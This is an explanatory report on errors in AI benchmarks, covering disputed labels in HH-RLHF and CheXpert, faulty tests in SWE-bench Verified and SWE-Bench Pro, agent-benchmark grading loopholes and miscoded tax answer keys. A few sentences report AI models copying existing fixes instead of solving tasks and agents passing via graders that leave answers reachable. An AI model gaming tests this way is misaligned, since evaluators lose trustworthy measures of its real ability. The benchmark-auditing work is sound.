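They agree on 80 images, so pₒ is 0.80. Each reports disease in 30% of the images. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "disease" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say "no disease" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

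Now suppose each radiologist reports disease in only 10 images, and the two never pick the same image. They still agree on 80 of the 100, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa falls to −0.11. The 80% figure alone doesn't show that they never agree on who is ill.

Kappa measures how much raters agree, but raters who agree can all be wrong. It is also a single number for the whole dataset, so it does not show which items they disagreed on.

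### What a majority vote discards

A majority answer, or a middle score, does not show how far the raters agreed. An X-ray that divides five radiologists 3 to 2 is recorded the same way as one on which all five agree. The vote also discards the minority opinion, which may have been right, for example because the minority included the only specialist on the panel. Another doctor brought in to settle a tie adds one more opinion, and a different doctor might have settled it the other way.

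*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disagreement a single reference score can hide. Six people had rated 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes, on a scale from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score for how well the message describes the change in only 8.5% of cases. In 45% of cases, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. The benchmark's reference score is the median, which doesn't show this spread.

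### The HH-RLHF audit

Developers use HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, to train models to be helpful and harmless and to test whether they are. Each record contains a conversation, two AI replies, and a label showing which reply a human rater preferred. If a model ranks the other reply higher, it loses a mark.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong labels in their test set of 8,552 pairs of replies. They measured the probability a language model gave each human choice, then showed the model similar labelled conversations, one at a time, and measured how much the probability changed. An unusually large fall suggests that a label conflicts with the labels on similar conversations. A large rise was also suspicious, because it mostly occurred when the model had initially given the human choice a very low probability.

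The team flagged the 450 pairs with the most extreme shifts. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each one with the similar record that contradicted it most and decided whether either label was wrong. It confirmed 191 errors, some of which were in the comparison records rather than the flagged pairs. Gemini found errors in 31.5% of the flagged pairs, compared with 18.4% of pairs chosen at random.

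One of the errors is hard to dispute. A user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive, and adds, "I think I am finez." The human rater preferred a reply that suggested trying to drive first as a test over one that advised against driving and offered to call an Uber.

Many other cases are less certain. No people took part in the confirmation. When the team repeated the confirmation with Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick, any two of the three models agreed on only 60% to 68% of the pairs. The models found errors in 38%, 35% and 25% of pairs, so chance alone would produce agreement of 53% to 57%. Kappa for any two models is therefore at most about 0.3. At least two models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38.

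Song and colleagues offer further evidence from three models they tested on the benchmark. The models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the 191 confirmed errors, but on only 35% to 39% of the whole test set. Part of that difference comes from the method, which selects labels that are unlikely according to a language model. The three models also disagreed with the human label on 53% to 61% of the flagged pairs that Gemini cleared. AI models may also share preferences that people don't have.

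The audit is good evidence that the test set contains bad labels and that the method finds them more often than random checking does, but it is weaker evidence of how many there are. The 18.4% figure for random pairs would imply a very large number, but it relies on Gemini alone, and some of those labels probably reflect a real difference of opinion.

### How rater agreement changes the gap between doctors and AI

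Disagreement also affects comparisons between AI and human experts. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a model of a biased coin. Suppose the reference answer is the majority view and each expert has a probability p of sharing it. An independent expert's expected accuracy is then p. If p is 0.6, a competent doctor will score about 60%, and someone who flips a fair coin will score about 50%. The doctor's chance of reaching 80% on 100 such images is about 1 in 60,000. If p is 0.9, the doctor will almost certainly reach 80%, while the coin-flipper will still score about 50%. Only items on which experts mostly agree can show a large difference between the doctor and the coin-flipper.

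The team tested this on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Five radiologists had labelled each image, and their majority label was the reference answer. The table compares the scores of three other radiologists with Gemini 3's on two findings: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and support devices, such as pacemakers. The scores are F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number from 0 to 1.

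| Finding | Radiologists who agreed | Images | Human F1 | Gemini 3 F1 | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| | 4 of 5 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| | 5 of 5 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| | All images | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| | 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| | 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
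| | All images | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Over all 500 images, Gemini looks about as good as the radiologists at finding enlarged hearts. It looks far worse on the 162 images where all five radiologists agreed, but only six of those (3.7%) showed an enlarged heart, and F1 is very sensitive to false alarms when positive cases are that rare. On the same 162 images, the radiologists were 98% accurate and Gemini was 91% accurate. The gap in accuracy was the same on images where four of the five agreed.

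The result for support devices is much more reliable, because about 158 of the 345 unanimous images contained a device. The radiologists still led by 0.22. Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed about 200,000 mammograms and again found a larger human lead where doctors agreed. That comparison is weaker because no independent doctor had read the images. The team took the human scores from the reference labels, so human accuracy on unanimous cases was necessarily 100%.

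Gemini's small lead on the most contested X-rays does not show that it is better at hard cases. He et al. found that similar leads can come from how researchers make the comparison. In their study, GPT-4 rated how well commit messages explain the reason for a change. On the contested messages, its agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while the human raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40. (The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters and ordered scores.) But a median of six ratings is steadier than one person's rating, which makes it easier to agree with. When He et al. compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

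Choosing items on which raters disagree also automatically lowers those raters' measured agreement. On contested summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the human raters by 0.43. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the AI's place and used the other raters' disagreement to identify contested summaries, that person appeared to lead by 0.39 to 0.48. CheXpert avoids this particular problem because the three radiologists who provided the human scores did not help set the reference answers.

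### Remedies

Benchmark makers can store more answers when correct answers differ only in form or when a question has a few correct answers. Ye and colleagues wrote rules that add equivalent forms of the stored answers, which raised scores by 1.06 percentage points on average without making any accepted answer wrong. Tidying the models' outputs too brought the gain to 1.34 points. The rules recovered only about 17% of the acceptable answers that the graders had rejected, because most of the rest were paraphrases. TextVQA already stores ten human answers per question, and its grader still rejected many good answers. A language model used as the grader can recognise far more paraphrases, but it makes some mistakes of its own.

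Ambiguous questions are best rewritten. Ansari and colleagues' experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, and had to exclude only one. However, scores from before and after such repairs are not strictly comparable.

When labelers really disagree, a benchmark can store the distribution of their labels. An X-ray that three of five radiologists called positive would have a reference value of 0.6, and a model that reported a 60% probability would score better than one that reported 95%. This keeps information that a majority vote discards, but a small panel gives an imprecise estimate. If 60% of all radiologists would call an image positive, the share in a random panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Elangovan and colleagues add that even with a distribution, experts are hard to tell apart from guessers when opinion is evenly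 split. The spread of opinion may be all there is to know about the quality of a commit message, but whether a patient's heart is enlarged doesn't depend on how radiologists vote.

Another option is to mark items as "ambiguous" and report their results separately. Elangovan and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to report results at each level of agreement, with the number of items and the share of positive cases. The mark is more useful if it comes with a reason, so that unclear questions, which can be rewritten, are kept apart from cases that are borderline in themselves, such as some X-rays. Letting models answer "ambiguous" is riskier, since a model could then give that answer in cases that a good doctor would decide.

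The simplest remedy is to drop contested items, but that can leave few items. That benchmark would shrink from 400 commit messages to 34 if it kept only those whose raters all agreed on how well the message describes the change. He and colleagues propose giving contested items less weight instead. The most contested half of the items would then count for 17% of the score for how well messages explain the reason for a change.

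Critics of dropping disputed items also object that it removes the cases that matter most, and the CheXpert figures strongly support this. By majority vote, 151 of the 500 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, but the five radiologists were unanimous on only six of those. A benchmark limited to unanimous images would lose 96% of the enlarged hearts and keep mostly X-rays that all five agreed did not show one. A model could do well on it and still be useless for the patients doctors need help with.

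The objection is much weaker when the question itself is flawed. Dropping the honeycomb item would only remove one badly specified problem from CritPt, whereas hospitals will keep seeing borderline hearts. Images of those hearts should stay in the benchmark, with their scores reported separately. Where possible, their reference answers should come from better evidence than another vote, such as an ultrasound of the heart.

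## When the answer key is a program

A benchmark can grade a short answer, such as the name of a constellation, by comparing it with a stored one. But programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so coding benchmarks run the model's code instead. They store tests, which are short programs that call the new code and check what it does, and the model earns the mark if its code passes. Benchmarks for agents (models that use software tools over many steps) also use a program, which checks the end result of the agent's work, such as the bookings in an airline's database.

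Tests largely avoid the trouble with "$5" and "5 dollars" because they check what the code does, not how it is written. But they also define the correct answer, and in the best-known benchmarks programmers wrote them for a different purpose.

### One task from bug report to verdict

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that the project's programmers have already dealt with. The benchmark also stores their fix, known as the gold patch, and the tests they submitted with it.

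*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The issue is a request for PolyFit, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, to handle missing data. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

The benchmark software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch has not broken something else. The result is

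g = t₁ × t₂ × … × tₖ

where each t is 1 if the patch passes that test and 0 if it fails. One unfair test is therefore enough to fail a good patch.

One agent's patch removed the missing x values and the missing y values separately, and stopped with an error if the two lists then had different lengths. The original test for this issue only used data with gaps in both x and y, so the patch passed and the task counted as solved. But the patch fails if only x has a gap. It can also pair the wrong values without raising an error. For example, if the x values are 1, 2, missing, 4 and the y values are 2, missing, 6, 8, removing the gaps separately leaves three values in each list. The code pairs x = 2 with y = 6, although they belong to different data points.

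The software also has to read the test results correctly. It searches a log for each test's name and outcome, but it mishandled entries that ran over two lines. In one task it recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. After fixing this step, Yu and colleagues found 79 wrong patches that had counted as correct in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks.

According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original programmers changed along with their fix, so a patch that breaks something elsewhere can still pass. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the setup alone, such as the computing resources an agent gets, can change scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate leading models.

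### Four faults

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorts most faulty tasks into four categories.

| Fault | Meaning | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require one particular implementation that the description does not mention | The tests for pylint, a code checker, import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never uses | Correct solutions fail |
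| Underspecified prompt | The tests require behaviour that the description omits and that a solver could not reasonably infer | A task from sympy, an algebra library, describes one bug, but the tests cover three | Correct solutions fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of what the description asks for | A task from NodeBB, a forum program, asks for registration without an email address, but the tests always supply one | Incomplete solutions pass |
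| Misleading prompt | The description contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | The description shows one space at the start of a line, but the tests expect two | Solutions that follow the description fail |

The NodeBB example comes from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, and the others come from OpenAI.

A set of tests classifies each patch as correct or wrong, so it can be evaluated like a medical test, by its sensitivity and specificity. Overly strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts lower sensitivity, the share of correct patches that the tests accept. Low-coverage tests lower specificity, the share of wrong patches that the tests reject. Rejecting correct patches lowers a model's score and accepting wrong ones raises it, so these errors can partly cancel out, and a plausible score is not evidence that the tests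 are sound.

Most of the faults arose because the programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, often after a long discussion that does not appear in the issue. They already knew what they had named the new function, and they had no reason to allow for other people's solutions.

Sometimes a test requires the wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives an example from the flipt project, whose programmers had accidentally made "is not one of" work the same way as "is one of". They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the correction. One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right answer is "true", but the test requires "false", so a model that writes the function correctly will fail the test.

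### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried once to remove such tasks. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI says it paid professional developers to check whether the tests were fair and the descriptions clear. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI published a selection of 500 in August 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second check. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault the engineers reported.

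They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 49 of these and covered behaviour missing from the description in 26. The remaining seven had other problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the true total could be higher, but the 59.4% rate should not be applied to them, because tasks that a model fails are more likely to be broken. The same bias arises when benchmark makers select questions by model failure. Since o3 solved the other 362 tasks consistently, few of them can have tests that reject most good solutions. They could easily have low-coverage tests, though, because such tests make a task easier to pass, so the audit was a poor way to find tasks that wrongly pass models.

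If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. But models did pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

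The three experts who reviewed each task in 2024 may have missed these faults because an overly strict test looks reasonable next to the official fix, which always passes. The fault is much easier to see when several different correct solutions fail the test.

### How often wrong code passes

Researchers look for low-coverage tests by starting from patches that passed. Yu, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that 26 of the 500 tasks had inadequate tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched much harder by having a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then adding tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected at least one patch that had originally passed on 251 of the 500 tasks. The difference between 26 and 251 shows how strongly such counts depend on search effort.

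The second team ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from 30 leading agents, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). If those rejections are right, a patch that passes SWE-bench Verified has at most about an 80% chance of being correct.

Making tests stronger can also make them too strict. The team checked its new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the official fix. It corrected these tests before calculating the figures above.

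Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One task asks for a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The official fix converts the password to text first, because the function that runs the program accepts only text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion, so they pass the original test, which uses a text password, but fail the new one, which uses a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. But the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention passwords stored as numbers, so a reviewer could object that the new test adds a hidden requirement. Somebody has to decide whether a competent programmer would have thought of a case that the description leaves out.

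Cases like this make the 19.8% figure somewhat uncertain, but they probably do not explain most of it. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They also found similarly weak tests in 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which models scored much lower at the time.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro uses larger changes from projects in several programming languages. Its makers added a list of requirements to each description to avoid hidden requirements, but this did not solve the problem. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported that many of its tests barely checked the requested behaviour, and that the lists often included details the tests never checked. The audit relied heavily on the model Claude, so its examples are more useful than its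 estimates of how common each fault is.

OpenAI later did its own audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

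The reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which can let a bad solution pass. The engineers judged these to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the agent-assisted review put the figure at only 4.1%. Leaving out this fault, the engineers' total is about 25% and the agent-assisted review's is about 23%. The evidence that roughly a quarter of the tasks can wrongly fail a good solution is therefore stronger than the evidence about how many wrongly pass a bad one.

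Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them more likely to judge a task faulty.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied existing fixes instead of solving the tasks.

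### What a pass rate of 80.3% implies

Before the audit, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 34% of the broken tasks (10.3/30).

More generally, if s is the pass rate and b is the share of broken tasks, the smallest possible pass rate on the broken tasks is

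(s − (1 − b)) / b

whenever s is greater than 1 − b. The result depends on which review is right.

| Source of the estimate | Broken tasks | Smallest pass rate on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted review | 27.4% | 28% |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | 30% | 34% |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 42% |

These figures are minimums because they assume the model solved every sound task. If it solved only 90% of the sound tasks, and 30% of the benchmark is broken, it must have passed 58% of the broken tasks.

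Low-coverage tests, which a model can pass with an incomplete solution, explain part of this but probably not all of it. By the engineers' figures, broken tasks contributed at least 14.4 points of the score, but tasks whose main fault was low coverage could contribute at most 9.4. The other five or more points must come from tasks with different main faults, most of which make correct solutions fail.

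A model can pass such a task honestly if it happens to choose the function name that the tests expect, or guesses a missing requirement from the surrounding code. It can also pass by remembering or copying the original fix, and the score alone does not show which happened. Still, the broken tasks cannot account for all of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, because even if the best model had passed every one of them, it would have solved about 72% of the sound tasks.

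### Agents and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Agents can change files, book tickets and use websites, so a grader has more to check. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers avoid mistakes. Its two main conditions are outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity requires that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Task validity requires that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

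The team applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven violated outcome validity and seven violated task validity. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. The ten were chosen partly for their popularity, so the figures do not describe agent benchmarks in general.

The clearest example is τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the bookings have not changed. An agent that does nothing also leaves the bookings unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks and scores 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The benchmark should include impossible requests because real agents have to handle them, but checking only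 the bookings does not show whether the agent properly refused or never responded.

KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips, had a flaw closer to those in SWE-bench. Its grader ran the code on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs graded as correct by about 31 percentage points.

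Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and their graders depended on details of the pages. The graders may have worked perfectly when OSWorld came out, but by the time of the study, changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section, and a leading agent's score there was 28 points too low.

Other graders had loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the task. Some benchmarks left the tests or reference answers accessible to the agent, and one cybersecurity benchmark accepted a trace of an attack as proof that it had worked. The checklist advises developers to isolate agents from the answers and to investigate odd results in trial runs, such as an agent succeeding only on the hardest tasks.

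### When the program that writes the answers is wrong

In some benchmarks, a program calculates the reference answers. This is common when the task is to apply written rules, such as tax law, to individual cases. A single mistake in the program can make many answers wrong.

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine such benchmarks. In RuleArena Tax, a model reads tax forms and calculates how much somebody owes, with a negative number for a refund. One line of the form instructs the taxpayer to subtract credits from tax and to enter 0 if the result is zero or less. The reference program left out that last step. It calculated

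(t − c) + o − p

where t is the tax, c the credits, o other taxes and p payments already made. The form requires

max(0, t − c) + o − p

In one case the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192, so the program carried forward −$1,090 instead of 0. Other taxes minus payments come to $703, so the stored answer was a refund of $387. A model that followed the form and answered that the taxpayer owed $703 was marked wrong. Correcting the step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

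Running the program again does not reveal such a mistake, because it produces the same wrong answer. A correct final answer does not prove that the program is right, either. In a case from another benchmark, DeonticBench, a taxpayer named Alice should get one $2,000 exemption for herself and one for her father, Bob. The program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, but the total is still $4,000. Anyone who used that program to explain the law or train a model would pass on the error.

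Wrong reference answers can also become part of later questions. OpenExempt tests models on how much of a debtor's property is protected from creditors, and some tasks supply the results of earlier steps. For one car worth $8,200, the supplied step gives a maximum protected amount of $4,450, but the final reference answer protects the full $8,200. Xiao and Cai added assumptions to make the questions clear, then tested the effect of the supplied steps on 69 cases. Haiku 5.5 answered 50 correctly with the published steps, 68 with corrected steps and 69 with no steps. The scores of two other models differed by no more than two answers between the published and corrected steps, so the harm depends on how much a model relies on the supplied steps.

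The largest effect came from the grading program for a set of tax questions in LegalBench, which deleted decimal points before reading the amount. It read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and marked it wrong, although the reference answer was $259,487 and the grader allowed a margin of about 10%. It also marked 0 wrong when 0 was the correct answer. The original grader marked only 8 or 9 of 96 answers correct for each of three models. With both errors fixed, the same responses scored between 87 and 91.

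These examples do not show how common such errors are. Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose code they could inspect, and for some they examined only selected cases. AI models helped with the reading, and no legal or tax experts took part. But most of the findings above depend on arithmetic that anyone can check.

### Tests written for the benchmark

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write coding benchmarks from scratch instead of adapting old bug fixes. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) partly does this. Open-source maintainers set detailed criteria for accepting a change to their projects. A solution earns a weighted score on these criteria, or zero if it fails an essential one. In October 2026 the best model scored 45.5%.

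Cognition, which sells a coding agent, says that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints, and it wants its benchmark to capture those weaknesses. A task description can therefore fairly omit a requirement if a good programmer could work it out from the code, but not if it depends on a name that only the original programmer knew. The maintainers who set the criteria have to tell the difference, and they know their own projects so well that they may overlook what an outsider cannot guess.

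Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail, whoever writes the tests. Publishers would have to release their audit results, list the hidden requirements in their tests, check for leaked solutions and report a second score on any cleaner subset. With that second score, readers would have the actual pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro's sound and broken tasks instead of the minimums calculated above.

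## What errors and corrections do to scores and rankings

Wrong reference answers usually lower every model's score. They can also put the wrong model in first place, depending on how often each model gives those same wrong answers.

### The score formula

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's items have wrong reference answers. A model answers a share a of the sound items correctly, and on a share m of the other items it gives the wrong answer that the benchmark has stored. The sound items add a(1 − e) to its score and the wrong ones add em, so the observed score is

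s = a(1 − e) + em

A model that makes no mistakes has a = 1 and m = 0, and scores 1 − e. If e is 6.5%, close to the share of faulty questions that the MMLU-Redux team estimated for MMLU, this model scores 93.5%. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong reference answers, and it then scores at most 1 − e(1 − m).

For two models, the difference in observed scores is

s₁ − s₂ = (1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(m₁ − m₂)

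If both models match wrong answers equally often, the last term is zero. The gap between them shrinks a little, but the better model stays ahead. The worse model takes the lead when

m₂ − m₁ > (a₁ − a₂)(1 − e)/e

Take e = 6.5% again. Model A is right on 96% of the sound items and matches 5% of the wrong answers. Model B is right on 95% and matches 25%. Their scores are

A: 0.96 × 0.935 + 0.05 × 0.065 ≈ 90.1%

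B: 0.95 × 0.935 + 0.25 × 0.065 ≈ 90.5%

So B leads, although A is better. At this error rate, a one-point advantage on the sound items disappears once the other model's m is 14.4 points higher. When m differs by 20 points, as it does here, the order reverses once e exceeds 4.8%.

Models can differ in m for several reasons. On a four-option question with a wrong key, random guessing matches the key 25% of the time and a correct answer never does, so guessing scores higher on average. A model may also have been trained on the answer key or on data that reflects the labellers' habits. Or it may reproduce a common misconception that the question's writer also held.

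### Near the ceiling

Wrong reference answers cause only a small part of a weak model's failures. As models improve, real failures become rarer while the number of wrong reference answers stays the same, so wrong answers account for a larger share of the failures. The table assumes e = 6.5% and m = 5%.

| Accuracy on sound items | Observed score | Share of lost marks due to wrong reference answers |
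|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.1% | 12% |
| 80% | 75.1% | 25% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 40% |
| 96% | 90.1% | 62% |
| 99% | 92.9% | 87% |

Whether two models can swap places depends on the gap between their scores, not on how high they score, so two weak models that are a point apart can swap too. But strong models are usually closer together, because they have less room to differ. If two models both get more than about 93% of the sound items right, their scores can differ by at most about 6.5 points on those items, which is also the most that the wrong items could add to one model's score.

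### Ten test sets from before the chatbot era

The best-known study of this problem, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), predates today's language models. It examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a sample when there were too many to review them all. The team counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

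| Dataset | Contents | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 categories | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 categories | 0.54% |
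| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |

The average is 3.3%. This figure is a minimum, because nobody in this part of the study checked items that the algorithm had not flagged.

These errors had not substantially changed the rankings on the benchmarks as they stood, although the paper's title suggests they had. When the team compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, correcting the labels left their order largely unchanged.

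The order changed drastically on the 1,428 images for which the crowd workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large model, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The large models had reproduced the labelling mistakes more often, so they had a higher m in the formula.

Northcutt and colleagues then tested how common mislabelled images would have to be to change the overall result. They deleted correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of images with corrected labels in the test set. At the initial share of 2.9%, ResNet-50 was more accurate than the smaller ResNet-18. At 9%, ResNet-18 was more accurate on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones, so anyone choosing by the usual score would have picked the wrong model. Northcutt and colleagues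 describe this as an increase of "just 6%", but by their own figures, reaching 9% means deleting about 69% of the correctly labelled images. The result is a realistic warning for companies with messy data of their own, but less of a concern for ImageNet users.

The way the team found the images may also have affected the result. They had used a ResNet-50 model to flag the images and generate the alternative labels, which gives similar models an advantage on the corrected set. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second, but this advantage cannot be the whole explanation, since ResNet-18 did even better.

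### FrontierMath: many errors, similar rankings

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI promised a full human review and released a second version on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147, or 42% of the original 350.

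Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that rankings on the new version are similar, despite the high error rate in the old one, and that all scores are higher.

The answer format probably explains much of this. Most FrontierMath answers are exact mathematical objects, often large whole numbers. Epoch AI made a mistake in the question of one public problem, and several models answered 281718171540. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* confirms that this was the right answer to the problem as written. A model has almost no chance of matching a wrong twelve-digit reference answer by luck. If m is close to zero for every model, the formula reduces to s = a(1 − e). Every score then shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same however large e is. A four-option test, where a model can match a wrong reference answer by luck, can be a worse guide to which of two models is better, even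 if it has far fewer errors.

The scores themselves were still badly wrong. Because 42% of the first version's problems were faulty and m was near zero, even a nearly perfect model could have scored only about 58%, and a reader could have mistaken it for a mediocre one.

### An audit of medical answer keys

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, compared twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, then had Claude Opus 5.5 check 612 of the reference answers. They gave Claude each question, its options and the published answer, but not the twelve models' answers. Claude flagged 136 questions. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, re-examined those questions and upheld 125 of the flags.

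| Questions | Total | Checked | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 107 | 65 |
| The four leading models divided | 445 | 445 | 60 |
| All twelve models right | 1,448 | 60 | 0 |
| All others | 1,076 | 0 | – |

Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The order of the twelve models stayed the same, except that two models that had tied no longer did.

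More than half of the removed questions could not have changed the models' ranking, because all twelve models missed them. Removing a question that every model fails leaves each model with the same number of correct answers out of a smaller total. These 107 questions only lower the highest possible score, by about 3.5 points.

Only questions that some models pass and others fail can affect the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro were tied at 86.83%, with 2,671 correct answers each. After the removal of the flagged questions, Flash scored 89.87% and Pro 89.56%, or 2,652 and 2,643 out of 2,951. Flash had therefore matched the answer key on 19 of those questions and Pro on 28. This nine-question difference put Flash ahead of Pro in the ranking, but it is too small to show that Flash is the better model.

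The audit is weaker evidence about the number of errors than about their effect. No clinician took part, and the reviewers judged only 22 of the 125 keys plainly wrong and three outdated. In 37 cases another option was equally defensible, and the remaining 63 questions were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The 1,076 unchecked questions could also include wrong keys that all four leading models rejected and a weaker model matched.

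### BIRD: when the leaders are too close to separate

Rankings are less secure on BIRD, which tests whether a system can turn English questions into database queries in SQL. The grader runs the system's query and the reference query and compares the results. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (*SALUS*, 2026) checked 200 random items by hand and found 68 wrong annotations (34%). Using an automatic method, they estimated an error rate of about 37% for the whole development set, the part of BIRD whose answers are public.

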